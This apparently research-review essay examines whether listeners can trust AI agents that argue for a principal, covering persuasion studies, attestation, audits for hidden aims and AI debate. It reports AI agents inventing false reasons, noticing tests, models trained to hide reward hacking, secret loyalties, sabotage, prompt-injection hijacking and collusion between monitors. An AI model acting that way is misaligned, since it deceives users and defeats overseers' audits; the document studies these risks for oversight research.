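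Reputation works better if it belongs to someone who cannot be discarded. If Alice knows that the AI speaks for Bob, and Bob is her neighbour or a company with a reputation to protect, she can hold him responsible for what it says. To do so, she needs reliable proof that the AI represents him and some way to discover lies, which is hard if the AI tells each listener something different in private. On a question such as how much a hen's suffering should count, events may never show who was right, so a record of accuracy can't build up.

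Appeals to authority seem to do little to make an AI more persuasive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." Another language model scored each message for its use of logic, emotion and appeals to credibility, such as citing a doctor. GPT-5 was less persuasive in conversations that relied more on credibility. That comparison covered only 32 conversations and was barely significant (p = 0.048), but 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same pattern. Neither comparison assigned the appeals at random, so the AI may have cited authorities more when it was already losing.

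#### Something to lose

Bob could also back his claim with money. Suppose he gains £100 if Alice believes him and loses £1,000 if the claim proves false. Making the claim is then worthwhile only if he thinks it has less than a 10% chance of proving false, so Alice learns something about what he believes when he makes the offer.

A bet can work even if Bob's identity is disposable, as long as somebody neutral holds the money. Alice doesn't need to know who he is or whether she will ever meet him again. But the stake has to be large enough to matter to him, and a rich manipulator can afford to lose more. They also need a question whose answer both will accept. A bet that the twelve studies are accurate would be useless, because they are accurate. Bob would have to bet on something his selection could not influence, such as the conclusion of an independent review of all thousand studies.

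A speaker can also have something to lose because he shares the listener's risk. A pilot has a good reason to tell passengers the truth about whether the plane is safe, because he is flying on it too. An AI agent bears no such risk itself, so only its principal can share the listener's risk.

#### Statements against interest

Listeners often trust someone more after he admits something that hurts his own case. Suppose again that Alice is 50% sure that Bob draws his facts at random. If all three facts he shows her are favourable, her belief in the claim rises to 57%. If he instead shows her two favourable facts and one unfavourable one, which we assume an advocate never does, she knows he drew them at random, and her belief rises to 60%. The weaker evidence persuades her more because she can take it at face value.

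Advocates can copy this, and if they all learned to include one unfavourable fact whenever they could, the same message would take Alice only to 53%. Disposable identities don't directly weaken an admission, because it doesn't depend on who the speaker is. But an AI trained on many conversations could learn which small admissions win the most trust, and Alice might then see them from honest and dishonest speakers alike.

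An admission is more convincing if it harms the speaker more than the trust it wins could help him. A drug company that publishes a failed trial of its main product is probably not doing so just to win trust, but a persuader who concedes a minor side effect before recommending the drug may well be. A listener needs to know enough about the subject to judge how damaging an admission is.

### How people allow for motives

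People are fairly good at this kind of reasoning when someone tells them what the speaker stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built a mathematical model of an ideal listener. In their model, a speaker recommends an option because it benefits the listener, because it benefits him, or both. He tries to increase

λ × (what the listener gains) + (1 − λ) × (what the speaker gains),

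where λ measures his benevolence from 0 (wholly selfish) to 1 (wholly altruistic). The listener works backwards from his advice to how good the option probably is for her. If he earns a large commission, that may be enough to explain why he recommended it, so his advice tells her less. An altruist's commission hardly matters. If she thinks he is wholly selfish, his advice does not change her mind at all.

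To compare the model with real people, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 Americans to imagine someone recommending a credit card to them. The recommender was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner, and would receive $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants trusted the recommendation more when they thought the recommender cared about them, and less when the recommender had more to gain. When a stranger stood to gain, some participants even rated the card worse than other cards, apparently because they suspected the stranger would push a bad one.

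*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) repeated the test with 626 people and added scenarios about buying a house and taking a medicine. The model's predictions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with people's average ratings across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. But a much simpler rule, which subtracted the incentive from the speaker's benevolence, did about as well.

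A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations. This time the listener shared the speaker's reward, so the credit card bonus, for instance, was split equally between them. The simple rule predicted that larger bonuses would reduce trust, but they increased it, as the model had predicted. So people considered whether they would gain too, rather than simply distrusting anyone who got paid. Individual answers matched the model much less closely than the averages did. The researchers also excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were shared.

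People also seem to discount a competitor's advice when the stakes are real. In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, pairs of players answered the same questions, and the first player advised the second. When the two competed, the advice was less honest and had less influence. Given a choice, most second players preferred spying on the first player to receiving advice. A minority preferred advice whatever the incentives, which would make them easy targets for a manipulator.

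These results are encouraging for Alice, but the participants had information that she may lack. The credit card scenarios named the speaker and stated his bonus, whereas an AI arguing for an undisclosed principal gives her neither piece of information. A clever speaker may also anticipate how listeners will interpret his choice of words. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Fang and colleagues suggesting that people don't guard against this, even though they are vigilant in other ways.

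### What happens when people know it is an AI

Lawmakers in several countries have proposed or passed rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels would make people more cautious. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies that were not very divisive, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

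The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made little difference. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Results with the AI label and with no label were almost identical. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The study tested only one message per policy, in mid-2024. Both labels described the author as an expert, so a plainer label might have worked differently.

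Participants may have been right to ignore the AI label. They all read the same words, and readers can't learn the motive behind a message just from knowing that an AI wrote it, because a human advocate, an honest researcher and a foreign government can all use the same model.

People may be less wary of a message when they think an AI wrote it. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people identically worded messages that opposed their views, and told them that either an AI or a human had written them. In the first study, on universal healthcare, people thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another participant. The second study compared ChatGPT with a human expert, and people still rated ChatGPT better on all three counts. The largest difference was in how much they thought the source wanted to persuade them, which they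 rated at 5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for the expert.

In another study, on vaccination, people were more open to the opposing view when they thought it came from Google's Bard than from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share the message and to look for more information. In a fourth study, on gun control, people who thought Google's PaLM 2 had written the message felt slightly warmer towards the other side afterwards than people who thought an advocacy group had written it (40.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0). Influencers and advocacy groups are not neutral, so some of the AI's advantage in these two studies may reflect distrust of the humans.

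These studies mostly measured how open people felt and found only preliminary evidence that people changed their minds, so the results don't conflict with the labelling experiment. Lu sees a possible use in reducing political polarisation. Her co-author Zakary Tormala was more cautious in an interview with Stanford's business school, which Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* He said the research took no position on whether the messages were accurate, and that greater openness to AI could be good or bad depending on the message.

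People hear an opponent's arguments as an attempt to win, but they are more willing to listen to the same arguments from an AI because it seems to have no side. Bob could take advantage of this openness. If he instructed the AI, it does have a side, and listeners are wrong to relax on the grounds that it doesn't. A listener who applied the credit card reasoning correctly would ask what the AI's principal stood to gain, but she may not think to ask unless she knows the AI has a principal.

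Other studies suggest that AI authorship does not consistently raise or lower persuasion. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes, people agreed more with an opponent they believed was an AI, but they may have decided it was an AI because they had agreed with it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. In that study, by contrast, the chatbot reduced people's belief in the theories more when they thought it was a person. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* found that viewers rated a video's narrator lower when they were told it was an AI, but did not find the video less credible.

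### Warnings about bias

A warning about what the AI favours should help more than a label, since it gives the listener something to correct for. The evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people talked to politically biased chatbots. About half of the participants recognised the bias when the researchers asked afterwards, but it had influenced them just as much as it had the others. They may have noticed it too late, or not known how far to correct for it.

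Warning people that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation about that view with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

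Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, 34.4% of those who saw no warning reversed it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

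The warning made people trust ChatGPT less and cut its persuasive effect by 28%, even though it was trying to correct their mistakes. The warning was about a general political slant, not about whether ChatGPT was reasoning fairly about taxes. Most of the effect also remained, so if ChatGPT had been trying to mislead people, a similar discount would have left it with considerable influence.

A rival could also exploit warnings about bias. If Bob can't persuade Alice, he may be able to persuade her that everyone else's AIs are biased, which takes him little effort and makes her less likely to learn from them. She would then be discounting what they say because of Bob's account of their motives, and she would have to decide how far to trust that account too.

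Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. Alice can learn a lot about Bob's honesty if she knows who he is, what he wants and what he would lose by misleading her, especially on questions that events will eventually settle. She can learn very little about an anonymous AI that may be gone tomorrow, and a label identifying it only as an AI hardly helps. It would help more to know whom it works for and what that person has to gain. But Alice would still be inferring how the AI argues from what that person wants, when she might be able to examine the AI's instructions and objectives directly.

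## Whether a delegated AI can be shown to argue in good faith

Nobody can look into Bob's mind to see why he chose the twelve studies. If an AI chose them, an examiner could read its instructions, run it again on different evidence, or inspect the model's internals. The argument's fourth premise is that even these checks would not show Alice whether the AI is arguing in good faith.

She really has four questions about it:

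- Is this the system Bob says it is?
- What has he instructed it to do?
- Does it have aims of its own?
- Did its training give it a slanted picture of the world?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Bob may be running the model he named but have instructed it not to mention the other 988 studies. His instructions may be fair, but the model may have a hidden tendency to side with meat producers. Even with fair instructions and no hidden aims, a model will mislead Alice if it learned about farm animals from biased texts.

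### Which system is speaking

Bob says his AI is a well-known model with a reputation for accuracy, but Alice sees only the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines one way to check, called attestation, which uses a sealed area inside a processor. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and model loaded into this area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Alice's computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the model's developer has published. Alice then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, rather than Bob, about which model is running.

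Attestation requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model, and it is not yet a complete solution. *VET Your Agent* (2025) found secure hardware, mathematical proofs of computation, and repeating the work on several computers each insufficient for today's agents, which typically call a company's model over the internet. Mathematical proofs still took far too much computation to be practical for large models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out a design for proving which model produced each reply from a commercial service. Its target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof for at most about one in a million replies.

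An examiner can also try to identify a model without the company's help by comparing its replies with those of a copy known to be genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains why this is hard. Honest companies run the same model with different settings and default instructions, which also change what it writes. A dishonest company may swap the model for only a small share of requests. Bob could use the reputable model for most of the conversation and a different model to choose the studies.

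Alice could know which model she is talking to and still not know whether it speaks for Bob. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an impostor that poses as a hospital's agent and sends fraudulent claims to an insurer.

Even perfect proof of the AI's identity would not show Alice how it reasons. According to *AI Identity* (2026), secure hardware confirms that the code running is the code someone loaded, but it cannot detect whether an attacker has hijacked the agent's reasoning. An attacker can do this by hiding new instructions in a document the agent reads. The hardware will keep running the hijacked agent, and the proof of its identity will still be valid.

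### What Bob told it to do

Bob could publish his instructions, but Alice would then need proof that the AI had received those instructions and no others. Attestation could provide that proof if the fingerprint covered everything Bob gave the AI. But *FlashProve-Next* treats hidden instructions as a secret to protect, so under that design Alice would learn which model had answered her but not what Bob had told it. A developer can publish its own standing instructions for a model, but these would not include anything Bob had added.

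*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a compromise in which Bob keeps his AI private but proves that a public program, which Alice can inspect, checked each reply before she saw it. This program might block claims that contradict reliable sources, but it would let all twelve studies through because they are accurate.

Even complete instructions may also leave out what matters most. Bob can honestly publish the instruction "tell Alice what the research in this folder shows" after choosing what to put in the folder, as in the earlier case of an honest AI with a dishonest principal. Or he can give the AI a vague task and let it decide how far to go on his behalf.

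### Testing copies where honesty would hurt Bob

An examiner can find out what Bob's AI would have said if the evidence had been different, which Alice cannot do with Bob himself. The examiner makes copies of the AI, gives some of them the thousand studies as they are, and gives the others a version with the findings reversed. An AI that argues in good faith will change its conclusion when the findings change, even if this hurts Bob, while an advocate will keep arguing for whatever conclusion helps him.

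With copies, testers can also run enough tests to catch rare failures. If the AI misled listeners in 1% of such cases, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the tests resemble the conversation Alice will have.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) ran tests of this kind in a simulated company. Four employees had their personal AI agents divide up some work. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees wanted to avoid the same colleague, who had a history of harassment and sexist comments. One of the two employees would have to work with him, and the agent running the discussion kept asking for concrete reasons. Each of the two agents could reveal the secret, invent a reason, decline to explain, or give in.

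The employees had told their agents to handle the matter, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. Of 140 agents built on models that anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed that an employee was well suited to the other task when her own messages showed that she was unprepared for it. Others presented a real consideration as the deciding one when it was not. The agents interacted in pairs, so the 135 results are not independent. Many people would forgive a lie that protects someone from a harasser, but the agents could have kept the secret honestly by declining to explain.

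Alice therefore can't infer how an AI will behave from innocent instructions or from the model's name. When Taraz and colleagues varied only the instructions about confidentiality, the share of agents that revealed the secret fell from 71% with no such instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. An AI that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does with Alice, and examiners cannot reliably solve this problem by reading its reasoning. Agents frequently acknowledged evidence against their own claims and still concluded that the claims were not false. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less dependable as evidence.

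### Aims of its own

A model may also have aims that nobody wrote into its instructions, because of how its developer trained it. Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such an aim in a 2025 auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the game and partly repeats it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's answers. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in this scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. The flaws rewarded odd habits, such as recommending films or using needless decimal places. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

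Investigators got only occasional clues when they probed the model's aim indirectly. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an AI assistant. In the replication, with a different model, both methods failed almost completely once the model had learned to resist questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside that model that appeared when it exploited the flaws, but they did not test whether this would have led an investigator to the aim.

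AI investigators have since played the original game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. Winning depended heavily on tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data, which a stranger like Alice would rarely have. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigators, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

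In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Using conversation alone, it made at least one correct guess 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%, mainly by giving the model the openings of many different texts to continue. Success varied greatly by behaviour. Conversation alone uncovered a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

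A clean audit should therefore reassure Alice only moderately. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob's AI has a hidden aim. Suppose also that an audit would find such an aim 58% of the time if it existed, and would never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.42) ÷ (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or just under 10%. With the weaker audit, it falls only to 14%. These figures also assume that the aim is about as hard to find as the ones researchers planted.

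### A slanted picture of the world

Bob's AI could pass every check described so far and still believe that hens barely feel pain, because most of its training data about hens came from poultry producers. It would then tell Alice so in good faith, like a person who has only ever read one newspaper. An audit for hidden aims would not reveal this bias, because the AI has no hidden aims.

The reversal test would help only partly. An AI might respond fairly to the studies an examiner gives it and still be mistaken about what most other studies have found. To detect this, the examiner would have to inspect the model's training data or compare its answers with a trustworthy outside source. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that checking the training data exposed planted examples that questioning the finished model had missed.

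Planted examples are easier to recognise than a general slant. Each text about hens might be accurate and reasonable, with the slant only in how many texts come from each side. An examiner needs a view of what a fair collection would contain before calling that proportion wrong. Alice had the same difficulty with the twelve studies, but here it applies to everything the model was trained on.

### When each side can read the other's program

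If Alice has a delegated AI too, she and Bob could let their AIs inspect each other. Game theory gives some reason to hope that this would help. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose they play once, for these payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2 each | Alice 0, Bob 3 |
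| **Alice defects** | Alice 3, Bob 0 | 1 each |

Alice gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would have got 2 if they had cooperated.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If Bob submits any other program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so they can cooperate without trusting each other or ever meeting again.

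This arrangement breaks easily because adding a meaningless comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proof instead of matching. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

When two such programs meet, both cooperate if they can search long enough, although this looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it can be proved. According to a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this much about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both programs can find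 it.

Another method suits programs that are hard to read. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Two of these would simulate each other until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 steps on average. Bob would do worse by submitting a program that always defects, because it would get 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating.

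Full access may not be necessary either. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. They see this mainly as a danger, because AI systems used to check one another might collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible promises can also enable extortion.

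Honest argument is much harder to verify than cooperation. "Cooperate" is one of two possible moves, and a proof can state exactly what it means for a program to make it. To prove that Bob's AI argues honestly, someone would have to define a fair summary of any body of evidence and show that the AI would give one whatever the evidence was. Nobody has defined a fair summary of the evidence on the suffering of hens. A listener may also never notice a slanted argument, whereas Alice's program in Tennenholtz's game detects a mismatch and has a set response to it.

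The programs in these results are also short, and the best language models score above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). But a language model's own behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Alice and Bob could agree to use identical models with identical instructions, as in Tennenholtz's solution, but if the instructions were "argue for your principal", they would have two equally slanted advocates.

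### Requiring true statements

A different approach is to set rules for what any AI may say. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should meet a standard of truthfulness whatever their principals want. It includes a way to judge whether a system has made a "negligent falsehood", roughly a false statement that it should have known to avoid. If institutions enforced the standard well, Alice could be fairly sure that Bob's AI had not obeyed an order to lie, even without seeing his instructions. She would also hear fewer of the false claims that persuasive models now make and listeners rarely notice.

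Bob's AI can meet the standard and still mislead her without saying anything false. An advocate who shows only three favourable facts out of ten meets it, and so do the agents in *Trilemma* that gave a true but secondary reason.

A truthfulness standard would still make selection harder to hide if Alice asked the right questions. She could ask, "Did you leave out any studies that point the other way?" and "Did Bob tell you which conclusion to support?" If either had happened, an AI that could not lie would have to admit it or refuse to answer, and a refusal would make her suspicious. This works best for questions with definite answers. If she asked whether the twelve studies were a fair sample, the AI could say yes under some generous meaning of "fair". The AI might also have a good reason to refuse, since Bob is entitled to some secrets.

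### Secrets, experts and developers

Bob can reasonably object to letting Alice read everything his AI has access to, which may include details about his health, what a friend told him in confidence, or the least he would accept in a negotiation. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent can prove to another that private data meet some condition without revealing the data. For example, Bob's AI could prove that an unpublished trial had more than 500 participants without identifying any of them. The proof would not show that the trial's records were accurate, and this method cannot prove that Bob presented the evidence fairly.

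Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside secure hardware, which hides the questions from Bob's side and the model from the examiner. The hardware signs the results for a public register, and Alice can later confirm that she is talking to the model that passed, which prevents Bob from sending one system to the examiner and another to her.

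Alice still has to understand the results, and she will probably depend on an expert or an AI to explain them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show how much this can matter. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts and a report on each model. A human researcher who read some of the transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the AI's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor's notes on individual transcripts had usually flagged the evidence against the other two, but the overall reports, which are most likely all Alice would see, left it out.

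Developers have influence that checking Bob will not reveal. If Alice's AI and Bob's AI both run on the same company's model, any slant in that model affects both, so comparing their answers won't expose it. Using different companies' models helps only if they don't share the slant. In the *DeliberationBench* study, six models from different developers changed people's opinions in much the same way. We can't tell from this agreement whether the models all presented the same good evidence or had learned similar biases from similar texts.

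For most conversations today, then, premise 4 is true. Bob doesn't have to let anyone examine his AI, and even a thorough examination could miss a hidden aim or slanted training. But much of this depends on what listeners and institutions demand. A legislature that heard from delegated AIs could require attested models, published instructions and several hundred reversal tests. It would then know more about how those AIs respond to evidence than it could learn about a human lobbyist.

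### Whether an AI can be a partner in deliberation

Passing such tests would not satisfy the political theorist Lowry Pressly. In his workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* (2026), he imagines a publicly owned AI, free to everyone, that discusses politics at least as well as people do. He argues that it still could not be a full partner in democratic deliberation.

He argues that partners in deliberation are equals, and that part of taking another citizen's reasons seriously is recognising that one could have been in her position, but nobody could have been born a computer program. Citizens also have to obey the laws that result from their discussions, and they can hold one another to account. A developer can alter or delete an AI, but the law cannot punish it. And citizens have to go on living alongside people they disagree with, whereas a user who tires of an AI can stop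 using it.

One reply is that a delegated AI has a person behind it. Bob could have been in Alice's position, he will live under the same law about farm animals, and he will still be her neighbour after the vote. Pressly accepts that an AI's owner can be accountable for it, but takes this as further evidence that the AI is only a tool. A defender of delegation can agree, because a tool such as a letter can carry one citizen's reasons to another. But Bob has to know and stand by what the AI says for him, so if it makes dozens of claims in a conversation he never reads, they are hardly his reasons.

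Delegation may also give a voice to people who would otherwise have none. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most of the people affected are absent. A human representative can't attend every meeting or remember every detail of what each tenant thinks. Low, Duys and colleagues think AI agents that deliberate for their users could greatly widen participation, but that the problems of designing and aligning them are poorly understood.

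Pressly's argument is about who has the standing to take part in a shared decision, not whom Alice can learn from. She could give an AI no say in the law on farm animals and still change her mind because of a study it showed her, but she would need to know what the AI had left out.

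## Opposing advocates and advisers of one's own

Alice may not have to judge Bob's good faith if somebody else has a reason to show her what his AI left out. In court, a juror doesn't need to trust either barrister, because each gains by exposing the other's omissions. AI could make similar arrangements cheap, by setting a rival AI against Bob's or giving Alice an adviser of her own. The argument's fifth premise is that neither would make up for what she cannot see.

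### Settling a large question by checking a small one

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one AI wins, the other loses.

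One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Bob's AI claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). So that Alice doesn't have to check all sixteen numbers, Bob's AI must split its total between the two halves of the range, and a rival AI picks the half whose count it disputes. Bob's AI then splits that count in the same way, and so on.

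| Range in dispute | Primes it contains | Primes Bob's AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

Alice only has to check that each split adds up and that 9 is not prime. Bob's AI could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but a false total always leaves at least one false half for the rival to challenge. If Bob's AI had truthfully claimed six, the rival would have had no false claim to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds.

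Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to show what debate between two AIs could achieve in principle. A judge who checks one AI's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

This method could also expose slanted evidence. Suppose Bob's AI claims that 700 of the thousand studies find that hens barely feel pain, when only 400 do. A rival that had read them all could narrow the dispute to one study in about ten rounds, and Alice would read only that one. This works only if the two AIs agree on which thousand studies count and each study has a clear result.

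Alice would learn less from an ordinary exchange of arguments. In the earlier example, there are ten facts, each of which favours a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40%. If two advocates each show Alice three facts that favour their own side, her belief in the claim should stay at 50%, because they could do this 82% of the time whether the claim was true or false. The rival has protected her from Bob's slant, but she has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. If both advocates continue until she has seen all ten facts, and seven favour the claim, her belief should rise to about 84%.

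The approach assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. They illustrate it with two AIs that debate where someone should go on holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska until one AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that paying for faster service would get her one in two weeks. If she stopped listening before that reply, she would choose wrongly. She needs debaters who find the decisive reply, and she has to understand it.

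### Mistakes that nobody can find

A rival can refute a false argument only if it can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither side can locate, even when both know it is there. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in practice.

Suppose Bob's AI claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. The AI divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. The rival can run a quick test showing that the number is almost certainly not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. Finding one could take longer than anyone can wait, which is why some encryption relies on numbers like this. The rival has to guess which range to challenge and will probably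 guess wrong, in which case Alice sees a false argument survive every challenge.

Bob's AI could do something similar with hens by building its case on hundreds of plausible statistical assumptions. A rival might be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to say which assumption caused the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make Bob's AI find the mistakes in the rival's doubts. Bob's AI, the "prover", still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The rival, the "estimator", now gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of choosing one to attack. Bob's AI then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right.

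If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor, the rival can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. Bob's AI doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't tell which estimate is badly wrong. It will probably pick an empty range, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it divides that range into ten again, the rival's estimates for the new ranges will be off by about one percentage point. Bob's AI therefore gains very little by hiding a mistake that even it can't find.

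Under certain assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power. But some correct arguments will lose, because the estimator can slightly doubt many of their parts. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole.

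The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be badly flawed without reversing the majority. By contrast, if a proof has a hundred steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is correct is only 37%. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The theorem still assumes that a person can judge the last and simplest claim correctly.

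Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence Alice in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a debater that must keep its estimates accurate to within some tolerance. The debater can tilt many estimates slightly in one direction and still win, and the tilts can convey information, which builds up from round to round, about a question nobody asked it to settle. Alice might learn the truth about hens and still come away with an impression of farmers that Bob's AI chose for her. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which would limit this particular strategy.

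### When people judge the debates

The early experiments had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of only one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about stories they had not read, but longer debates went better. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which members of New York University's debating team argued for opposite answers and quoted passages from the story. Judges who saw only those passages eventually answered about 84% of questions correctly, roughly 10 points better than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. After months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer 6% or 7% of the time.

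By 2024, researchers were using AI debaters, and Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the results of that period in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy. But when the debaters had no private text, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

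Two more recent studies with human judges compared debate with a single adviser. In both, the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Study | What the judge saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

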